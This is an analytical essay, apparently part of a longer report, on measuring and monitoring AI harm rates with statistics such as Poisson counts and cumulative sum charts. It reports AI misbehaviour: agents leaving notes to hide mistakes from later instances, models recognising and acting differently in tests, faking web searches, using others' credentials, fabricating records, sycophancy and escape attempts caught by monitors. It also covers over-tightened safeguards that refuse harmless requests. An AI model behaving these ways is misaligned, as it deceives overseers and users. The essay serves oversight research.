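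A developer can also correct some of the undercount by running known harmful conversations through its monitors and measuring what share they catch. If the monitors catch 600 out of 1,000, the developer knows roughly how far to adjust its figures for harm visible in conversations, but not for harm that only appears later in someone's life. The lack of standard categories makes it much harder to compare two developers than to follow one developer's trend, because a developer can keep its own definition the same or recalculate old figures when the definition changes.

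The most serious objection to abandoning harm rates is that nobody could then tell whether the safeguards work. Suppose the second safeguard in the earlier example weakens and stops only 80% of the 500 dangerous requests that reach it. Recorded near misses fall from 490 to 400, while harmful answers rise from ten to 100. A developer that watched only near misses would wrongly conclude that the safeguards had improved.

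Ziosi and colleagues report that evidence on how well AI safeguards work in practice is severely limited. They also report that an international standard on risk assessment stresses comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. A developer that predicts 10 harmful answers a week and finds 100 learns that its model of the risk is wrong.

How useful such a record is for judging future models depends partly on how AI develops. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI defends gradual release by arguing that real-world use improves its understanding of safety and misuse. It links this approach to its belief that AI progress is continuous, and notes that people who expected sudden jumps were more likely to see the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety. The current model's harm rate is useful evidence about its successor if the two are similar, but if abilities jump, decisions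 have to rely more on capability tests and safety cases.

### Excursions in leading indicators

The question of how to treat excursions remains if leading indicators replace harm rates. OpenAI's agents write summaries of their work so that later instances can continue it, and some summaries included instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from then on. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra. These are rates of misbehaviour, even if nobody was harmed. They also depend on how OpenAI defined hiding a mistake and which summaries it monitored.

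Suppose OpenAI set a target of 0.5% for its next model, and the share rose to 0.8% for one week before falling back to 0.3%. As with a harm rate, OpenAI would have to decide whether to count that week as a breach, average it with the others, or investigate first.

Safety cases raise the same question in both their conclusions and their supporting claims. Anthropic writes that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, which is a limit on estimated risk. Many of the supporting claims are rates too. A claim that a model has no route to the internet allows no excursions, because a single escape disproves it. But if a safety case assumes that monitors catch at least 95% of escape attempts, and they catch 93 out of 100 in the latest test, the developer has to decide whether the monitors have become worse or the result was bad luck.

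## Whether a real rise can be told from chance

A monitor that catches 95% of escape attempts on average will still catch 93 or fewer in nearly a quarter of tests with 100 attempts, so a single result of 93 is weak evidence that it has become worse. The same problem is more severe for counts of harm, because rarer harms give fewer cases to count.

### What chance does to a small count

When each of many conversations has a tiny, independent chance of causing harm, the number of cases in a sample follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of cases is *m*, the probability of finding exactly *k* is

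P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

In the running example, reviewers expect two cases in their weekly sample of 2 million conversations when the rate is at the target. The formula gives a 14% chance of no cases, 27% of one, 27% of two, 18% of three, 9% of four, 4% of five and just under 2% of six or more.

Three or more cases appear in about 32% of weeks, so a weekly limit set at the target produces many false alarms.

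The developer could wait for a higher count before investigating, such as six or more cases in a week, which occurs only about once in 60 weeks at the target rate. But if the true rate doubles to an average of four cases a week, reviewers will find six or more in only 21% of weeks. The increase will then take 4.7 weeks on average to trigger an investigation, and about one time in eleven it will take more than ten weeks.

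A rule based on single weeks also uses no data from earlier weeks. Five cases a week for five weeks in a row would not trigger it, although at the target rate the chance of finding 25 cases in five weeks is less than one in 10,000.

### The cumulative sum chart

A *cumulative sum chart* keeps a running score, *S*, that combines the evidence from successive weeks. To detect a rise from two cases a week to four, the developer updates the score each week with

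*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − 2.885)

where *x* is the number of cases that week. The score rises in weeks with three or more cases and falls in weeks with two or fewer. It never drops below zero, so a long quiet spell can't build up a credit that hides a later rise.

A week with *x* cases is 2^*x* × e^(−2) times as likely at the doubled rate, where reviewers expect four cases, as at the target, where they expect two. This ratio equals one when *x* is 2 ÷ ln 2, which gives the figure 2.885. Higher counts favour the doubled rate, and lower counts favour the target.

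Suppose the reviewers find 2, 4, 3, 5 and 4 cases in five successive weeks:

| Week | Cases | Change in the score | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.885 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1.115 | 1.115 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.115 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 5 | +2.115 | 3.345 |
| 5 | 4 | +1.115 | 4.46 |

The score reaches 4.46 although no week had six cases. Each point doubles the weight of evidence, so 4.46 means the last four counts are 22 times as likely at the doubled rate as at the target. This figure overstates the evidence, because the score is in effect counted from whichever week makes the recent past look worst.

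The developer has to choose the *alarm height*, the score at which the chart fires. The chart would have fired in the fifth week at a height of 4, but would not have fired yet at a height of 5. The table compares several heights with rules about single weeks, assuming the score is zero when the rate doubles.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms at the target | Average delay after the rate doubles |
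|---|---|---|
| Three or more cases in a week | 3 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Five or more | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| Six or more | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| Seven or more | 220 weeks | 9.0 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, height 3 | about 37 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, height 4 | about 84 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, height 5 | about 180 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, height 6 | about 400 weeks | 6.1 weeks |

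Raising the alarm height by one point adds about a week of delay and roughly halves the frequency of false alarms. A height of 4 gives a shorter delay and fewer false alarms than the six-case rule. At a height of 5, false alarms are nearly as rare as under the seven-case rule, but the chart detects a doubling almost four weeks sooner. The aviation alert levels also combine successive periods, though more crudely.

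A smaller rise takes much longer to detect. If the rate goes up by half, to three cases a week, a chart with a height of 4 takes 10 to 11 weeks on average to detect the rise, and the six-case rule takes about 12.

Reviewing more conversations helps more than improving the rule. If reviewers read 20 million conversations a week, they would expect 20 cases at the target rate and 40 if the rate doubled. An alarm set at 31 cases would go off falsely about once every 74 weeks, and would catch a doubling in its first week more than 90% of the time.

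### When reviewers find nothing

For very rare harms, the count is usually zero. If each conversation has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that *n* conversations cause none is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* conversations without harm, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

Suppose the target is one case per billion conversations, perhaps because the harm is serious help with a biological weapon. To show that it meets the target, the developer needs to screen 3 billion conversations without finding a case. At 2 million a week, that takes 1,500 weeks, or about 29 years. Screening all 100 million weekly conversations would shorten this to 30 weeks.

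Even then, the assistant would probably fail if its true rate were exactly at the target, because that rate would produce three cases on average in those 30 weeks. Its true rate would have to be about one per 28 billion for there to be a 90% chance of finding none. If a single case were found, the developer would need 4.7 billion conversations in total to support the same claim.

A record of zeros also gives little warning of a rise. At a rate of one per billion, the weekly sample should contain a case about once in ten years. If the rate rose a hundredfold, reviewers would still wait about five weeks on average for the first case.

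### False flags

Screening all 100 million conversations requires an automated classifier, and the rarer the harm, the more the classifier's mistakes outnumber the real cases.

Suppose the true rate is at the target of one per billion, and a classifier catches every real case but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a million. Each week it flags about 100 harmless conversations and, on average, 0.1 real cases. The observed rate is about a thousand times the target, and only about one flag in a thousand is a real case. If the true rate doubled, the expected number of weekly flags would rise from 100.1 to 100.2. Chance alone moves the weekly count up or down by about ten, so detecting the doubling from the flags would take more than a thousand years.

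People can check 100 flags a week, which removes most of the mistakes. But if they wrongly confirm one false flag in 100, they will report about one false case a week, and the harm rate will still look ten times as high as the target. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed far more often than one time in 100, so that error rate may be optimistic for harms that take judgement to recognise.

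Classifiers also miss real harm. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that AI judges may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from the same company. A judge may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. If a new model adds warnings more often, the observed rate could fall without any reduction in harm, even with the same classifier.

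Anthropic also argues that evaluators should judge whole conversations. In one of its examples, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless by itself, so a classifier that reads one reply at a time could miss the scam.

### Why real counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts

The calculations so far assume that cases are independent and that nothing else changes. In practice, harmful events often come in clusters. Suppose a trick for getting past a safeguard spreads on a forum, and each outbreak puts exactly three cases into the reviewers' sample. An average of two cases a week then means an average of two outbreaks every three weeks. Six or more cases appear whenever two or more outbreaks fall in the same week, which happens about one week in seven, compared with one in 60 if cases are independent.

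If a developer samples one conversation in 50, an outbreak needs about 150 cases in the full traffic for three to appear in the sample, so the developer can mostly ignore small clusters. A developer that screens every conversation can't ignore them, but it can count each outbreak once or set its alarm level based on how much the count varied in the past.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though the reverse was true for the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during the period, so the variation while a model was in use was not all due to chance.

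Changes between models can still be large. The table shows how many replies per 100,000 contained some kinds of disallowed content, according to OpenAI's automated graders:

| Content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
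| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

These rates measure bad replies, not harm, but they show how quickly a baseline can become outdated. A developer that used GPT-5.1's rate of hateful content as its baseline would have seen a large improvement with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 would then have looked almost unchanged from that baseline, even though its rate was more than double its predecessor's.

A developer that measures a new baseline after each update has few cases to work with. In four weeks at the target rate, reviewers expect eight cases but could easily find three to 14, which would put the baseline anywhere between about 0.4 and 1.75 per million. A baseline that is too low by chance makes ordinary weeks look like a rise, and one that is too high can hide a real rise. Comparing every model with the same fixed target avoids this problem.

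Frequent updates also leave little time to detect a problem. If a developer released a new model every four weeks, the six-case rule would miss a doubling of the current model's harm rate nearly four times in ten.

A change in the mix of users can also shift the count. The developer can correct for this by calculating a rate for each group and combining the rates in fixed proportions, but this divides an already small sample. If two expected cases a week are split equally among ten groups, each group has 0.2 expected cases a week. A cumulative sum chart for one group would then take about ten times as long to detect a doubling, or around 42 weeks.

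A count of cases also doesn't measure their severity. Suppose bad financial advice costs most of its victims $100, but one in 1,000 loses $1 million. The average loss is about $1,100. The reviewers find about 104 cases a year, and in nine years out of ten their sample includes none of the million-dollar losses. In those years they would estimate the average at $100. They would probably not notice if the large losses became twice as common. Averages are unreliable for harms with such a heavy tail, so the developer should investigate the largest cases individually.

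The more often a developer looks for a rise, the more often it will find one by chance. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. If a developer did the same, expected two cases a week in each category and applied the six-case rule to all of them, at least one category would give a false alarm in 28% of weeks. Checking several languages and several averaging windows as well would produce more false alarms.

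A developer can limit this by deciding in advance what it will test and dividing a fixed chance of error among the tests. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, they allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten kinds, or 0.5% for each. They assumed that they would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A kind must be expected to occur 20 times for the chance of seeing fewer than ten to be only 0.5%. They could therefore rule out new misbehaviour only down to a rate of about one in 35,000 replies.

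### How rare a harm each trigger can follow

These calculations give a rough limit for each trigger. The table shows the rarest target for which it works, assuming independent cases and accurate checking:

| Trigger | Reviewers read 2 million conversations a week | The developer screens all 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| One week's count, to detect a doubling in about a week | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 million |
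| Cumulative sum updated weekly, to detect a doubling in about four weeks | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Yearly average, to detect a doubling after a full year | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 260 million |
| Cumulative sum updated every 12 weeks, to detect a doubling in about a year | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 600 million |
| A year without a case, to show that the rate is below the target | 1 in 35 million | 1 in 1.7 billion |

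The right-hand column is hard to achieve because it requires a classifier that misses few cases and reviewers whose mistakes are rarer than the harm. For a harm with a rate of one in 600 million, reviewers could wrongly confirm only a tiny fraction of the flags.

A rule that responds to the first confirmed case doesn't depend on a rate, so it doesn't have this limit. However, the rule can't prevent that case and works only if the developer detects it. A developer that samples one in every 50 conversations would miss it 98% of the time.

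Near misses are easier to track. In the earlier example of 490 near misses a week, chance moves the count by only about 22 either way, so a rise to 560 would stand out within a week. For harms, Gomez and colleagues think reliable baselines will probably require developers to pool their data, because so few AI incidents are on record. Five developers of the same size could together track a harm about five times as rare as one could alone, if they all counted it the same way.

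OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. A developer needs a way to estimate the rate of harms that the table doesn't cover without waiting for cases to occur.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that it refuses today might still draw a harmful answer once in a million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They can often calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear.

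They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts draws a harmful answer about once in 9 million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts draws one about once in 3,000 attempts. The natural logarithm of the number of attempts halves, from 16 to 8. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous of 10,000 should draw a harmful answer about once in 55 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in seven. A test with 1,000 prompts and one answer to each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

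The method turns each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). It fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends the line to a larger number of prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests, written by another AI model, for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

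This is useful for deciding whether a release could be dangerous, but much too rough to detect a doubling. The tests also reached at most a thousand times beyond the initial sample, and the researchers drew both sets of prompts from the same source. Real users may behave differently, especially if they adapt their requests to get past safeguards.

A later test exposed this weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

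They identify three sources of error. Chance in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. The scores may also not follow a straight line, which can bias the forecast either way. The most worrying source is that real use may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because no method of extending the line can then reveal the danger. For a developer, an underestimate is the worse mistake, since it suggests that a dangerous model is safe.

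Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the forecasts' average squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with hidden traps. The training also improved forecasts for the toxic prompts. However, these are small experiments, and nobody has shown that the approach works for a catastrophic harm in a frontier model.

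*Importance sampling* addresses the narrower problem of estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful ones much more often, and weight each answer by how likely the normal model would be to give it. If the normal model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten, 500 attempts would produce about 50 harmful answers from the unsafe version and probably none from the normal model. Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

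To turn such an estimate into a harm rate, a developer must also know how often users send prompts of that kind. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and finds that the probability varies substantially between models and with the assumed mix of prompts. Researchers are still developing these estimation methods, as in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026).

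OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for ways to make its models misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records, for example. A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Jones and colleagues note that a search may find behaviour so rare that it would never occur in use, and may miss other behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

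### Simulated deployments

OpenAI's method of having different models continue the same real conversations also comes closest to forecasting an ordinary harm rate. Before a release, Williams and colleagues count the new model's bad replies in these conversations. After the release, they count bad replies in real traffic and compare the two results.

The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously caused trouble, was right in seven. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

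But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming each would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better mainly where rates changed a lot. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

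A developer could use such a forecast as a provisional baseline on the day of release, instead of waiting weeks to collect cases. But the forecast may be off by a factor of two to five, so the developer could not use it to tell whether the rate had doubled. The method also doesn't work for very rare harms. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

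### The gap between tests and real use

Developers could avoid the shortage of cases by tracking failure rates in safety tests, where they can produce as many failures as they need. But models may behave differently in tests.

One reason is that models often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from every traditional test as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and simulated conversations. OpenAI found that a model's reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", increased over some of its training.

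At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the test, though one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is testing them.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports figures from a test of whether models respected warnings and from real cases in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

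The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in a test, its success rate did not change significantly, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the rate substantially up or down. The evidence covers only six models, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

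A rising failure rate in a test might therefore mean that a new model is more dangerous, or that it misunderstands the test more often. If the gap between test and real use is 10 points for one model and 37 for another, the two could behave equally well in real use and score 27 points apart. Still, OpenAI found that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use. A developer can reasonably treat a worse score as a reason to look at real conversations, but can't infer a change in the harm rate from the score alone. OpenAI has begun to track the gap, which would show whether a test still predicts real behaviour as its models change.

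## What waiting costs and what reacting costs

When an alarm is based on only a few cases, a developer can't be sure that the harm rate has risen. The developer can leave the system alone while investigating, or change it immediately. Either choice may harm people, so the developer needs to estimate how much harm to expect from each.

### The comparison

If the rise is real, waiting costs the extra harm per week multiplied by the number of weeks. If the alarm is false, acting costs whatever a needless remedy costs. The developer should act immediately when

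*p* × *H* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the probability that the rise is real, *H* is the extra harm per week, *t* is the number of weeks that waiting would add, and *C* is the cost of a needless remedial action. The cost of the remedy appears only on the right because a developer with a real fault has to pay for the remedy anyway, this week or later.

In the running example, a doubled rate adds 100 serious harms a week. The six-case rule takes 4.7 weeks on average to detect the doubling, so about 470 extra harms happen before the alarm. A further week of investigation would add about 100 more, and only these depend on what the developer does next.

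The probability *p* depends on both the trigger and how common real rises are. Suppose the rate doubles about once every two years. The six-case rule gives a false alarm about once in 60 weeks, so in two years the developer should expect one real alarm and 1.7 false ones. That makes *p* about 37%. A cumulative sum chart with an alarm height of 5 gives a false alarm about once in 180 weeks, which raises *p* to about 63%.

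The cost *C* is harder to estimate. A rollback may bring back old faults and disrupt companies that built products on the newer version. Suppose the developer judges a needless rollback to be as bad as 150 serious harms. After an alarm from the six-case rule, the average loss is equivalent to 37 serious harms for a week of investigation and 95 for an immediate rollback, so the developer should investigate. After an alarm from the chart, the average loss is 63 for investigation and 55 for rollback, so it should roll back. The figure of 150 is partly a value judgement, and a developer that chose 50 instead would roll back in both cases.

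The same reasoning helps choose the alarm height. The table adds the harm that happens before the chart detects a real doubling to the harm from false alarms, both measured in serious harms per year. A false alarm counts as 10 serious harms if it leads only to an investigation and as 150 if it leads to a rollback.

| Alarm height | Each alarm leads to an investigation | Each alarm leads to a rollback |
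|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 180 | about 380 |
| 4 | about 220 | about 300 |
| 5 | about 260 | about 300 |
| 6 | about 310 | about 320 |

A developer that investigates first should choose the most sensitive of the four settings, while one that always rolls back should set the alarm at 4 or 5. The left-hand column leaves out the harm during the investigations themselves, about 50 a year if each investigation takes a week. Even with that included, investigating at a height of 3 gives a lower total than any of the rollback rules.

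### Severity, reversibility and growth

Greater severity changes the answer by raising *H*. If each harm in the example were ten times as severe, waiting a week after an alarm from the six-case rule would be as bad as 370 of the original harms. If a needless rollback were still only as bad as 150 of them, the developer should act at once.

*H* is lower if the developer can repair or compensate for the harm, and *C* is lower if the remedy is easy to reverse, such as a setting that engineers can switch back within an hour. Withdrawing a product can be harder to reverse if its users have moved to a less safe product by the time it returns.

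The formula also assumes that the extra harm stays the same each week, but it may grow if users are sharing a way to defeat a safeguard. At a constant 100 extra harms a week, the total after four weeks is 400. If the weekly number starts at 100 and doubles each week, the total is 1,500, and the fifth week adds 1,600. A developer that sees this kind of growth should act on weaker evidence.

Averages are least helpful for catastrophes. A 1% chance of an incident that kills 10,000 people averages 100 deaths, but a developer that ignored the danger would have a 99% chance of seeing no incident. It would learn almost nothing from the lack of an incident about whether its 1% estimate was right.

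### A rise that nobody could doubt

In some cases *p* is close to one from the start, so an investigation adds little. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photos of real women and children, removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives the period as 29 December to 9 January.

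The figure of 6,700 images an hour, which Gomez and colleagues give as the peak, is an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). It comes from a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh of images that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The nonprofit's 3 million images over 11 days average about 11,400 an hour, so either the rate was higher on other days or the two counts used different definitions.

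On 5 January, the research group AI Forensics reported that about half of 20,000 images from Grok's account on X showed people in minimal attire. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* says that X first limited image editing to paying users and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Engadget reports that X restricted the feature on 14 January. At Oh's rate, each day of delay meant about 160,000 more images, or about 1.4 million over the nine days. That total is too high if limiting editing to paying users had already reduced the daily number.

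The restrictions had a large effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. However, people could still make far more explicit images through Grok's own website and app. A remedy that covers one route may push some of the harm to another, and a developer that measured only the first route would overestimate the remedy's success.

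A needless restriction would have done little harm here, since users would have lost a way to edit photos for a week or two. The images were also public, so outsiders could count them within days. The case supports fast action when harm is frequent, visible and easy to stop, but it provides no evidence about what to do when a weekly sample has four cases of harm instead of two. It is also memorable because the response was slow, since there would not have been millions of images to report if X had blocked the edits on the first day.

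### Deming's funnel

The opposite mistake is to treat every bad week as a sign of a fault. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel and marbles to demonstrate the harm this does. An operator aims the funnel at a marked point on a table and drops marbles through it. The marbles scatter around the point even though the funnel stays still.

The operator then tries to improve the result. When a marble lands 3 cm to the right, he moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. But the miss was due to chance, so a marble that would have hit the mark now lands 3 cm to the left of it. Each landing point combines the luck of the current drop with the reversed luck of the one before. If the variance of the scatter was σ² with the funnel at rest, it is now

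σ² + σ² = 2σ²

so the typical miss is about 41% larger. If the operator measures each correction from the mark instead of from the funnel's current position, the swings keep growing.

A developer could make the same mistake with the weekly sample. Suppose it adjusts a safeguard each week to cancel the difference between the count and the expected two cases. By chance, reviewers will find no cases in about one week in seven. The developer would then loosen the safeguard until it expected four cases, which would double the true harm rate.

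Developers are more likely to tighten a safeguard after every bad week, and leave it tight, than to loosen it after one quiet week. Even if the harm rate stayed at the target, chance alone would produce about 17 bad weeks a year. If each tightening wrongly blocked another 0.5% of harmless requests, the assistant would be refusing about 8% of them after a year, even though nothing was wrong with the system. The changes would also make the baseline harder to use, because each week's count would come from a slightly different system.

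The experiment is an imperfect guide to harm rates for two reasons. On Deming's table, a miss to the left is as bad as a miss to the right, whereas a harm rate below the target is welcome. His advice to leave the funnel alone also assumes that nothing has disturbed it. If someone knocks it 10 cm aside, every later marble will miss by about 10 cm until the operator moves it back.

An operator who doesn't know whether the funnel has moved can correct only part of each miss. If he corrects a share λ, the variance settles at 2σ² ÷ (2 − λ). Correcting a fifth of each miss adds only about 11% to the variance and still removes about half of a real shift within three drops. For a developer, this supports small, reversible adjustments when the evidence is weak. Large changes should wait for a trigger that combines several weeks of data.

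### Rolling back before knowing the cause

OpenAI took a large step quickly in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acted within days:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
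| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Released the update to users |
| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But its tests on prepared questions looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. Withholding the update for another week would have done users very little harm, so even a modest probability of a fault could have justified the delay.

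OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update before it had fully established the cause of the fault, and was still working on a full explanation when it published its account on 2 May. It initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might together have made the model too inclined to agree with users. One of these changes rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Testing every combination of changes before acting could have taken weeks, and the faulty version would have stayed in use during that time. OpenAI had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

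OpenAI also spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new problems, while the changed instructions already reduced the harm. A hurried fix can be worse than a short delay. Suppose a fix released immediately has a 20% chance of introducing a new fault, which would cause 300 harms before anyone noticed. The expected number of harms is then 60. If two days of testing reduce the chance to 5%, the new fault accounts for 15 expected harms, and two more days at a doubled harm rate add about 29. The total is 44, so the delay is worthwhile. If testing took a week, the 100 extra harms would outweigh the benefit.

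This case was unusually easy because the fault appeared within days of one identifiable update, an earlier version was available, and sycophancy was common enough for ordinary users to notice. If a rare harm grew over six months and several updates, the developer would be unsure which version to restore. OpenAI published no count of people harmed, so nobody can calculate how much harm the quick rollback prevented.

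The rollback also did not make GPT-4o safe. A rollback restores the earlier harm rate, which may already have been too high. According to Digital Trends, a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026 associated GPT-4o with several cases of serious harm after long conversations. The Journal counted at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, but some of these cases involved other models, and the reported links do not establish that a chatbot caused any of them. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

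### A precaution during the investigation

Besides waiting or rolling back, a developer can take a temporary precaution that removes part of the extra harm while the investigation goes on, as OpenAI did when it changed the standing instructions.

In the running example, suppose a stricter safeguard on the topics where most cases occur would stop 70 of the 100 extra harms a week. It would also refuse some people who needed help, at a cost equal to 10 serious harms. After an alarm from the six-case rule, the options compare as follows:

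| Choice for the week | Cost if the rise is real | Cost if the alarm is false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and change nothing | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Roll back immediately | 0 | 150 | 95 |
| Investigate with the stricter safeguard | 40 | 10 | 21 |

The precaution works best because it has few drawbacks and targets the likely source of the harm. If the developer had guessed the wrong topics and the safeguard stopped only 20 extra harms, the average cost would be 39, slightly worse than changing nothing. So it often makes sense to spend the first hours of an investigation finding out where the cases come from, even before anyone knows what is causing them.

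Another precaution is to stop the exposure from growing. A developer that has given an update to a tenth of its users can hold it there until the investigators finish. This doesn't prevent any harm to users who already have the update, but the only downside for the others is a delay.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A precaution can fail because it relies on a wrong assumption, as one did after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond when an aircraft pitches down by itself. Aerospace America (2019) reports that the directive did not mention MCAS.

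The FAA then estimated the remaining risk on 3 December 2018, according to the US House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX. It predicted that, even with the directive, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in 30 years if nobody corrected the software. That averages one crash every two years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and allowed the aircraft to keep flying in the meantime.

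On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight became the second 737 MAX to crash. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the crashes, increasing the fleet to 387.

The average of one crash every two years overstates the risk the FAA believed it was taking, because fewer than a tenth of the 4,800 aircraft were flying. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. If about 350 aircraft flew for the eight months until the fix, the predicted chance of a crash was about one in 40, and the expected number of deaths was roughly five. This rough calculation suggests why officials could regard eight months as an acceptable wait.

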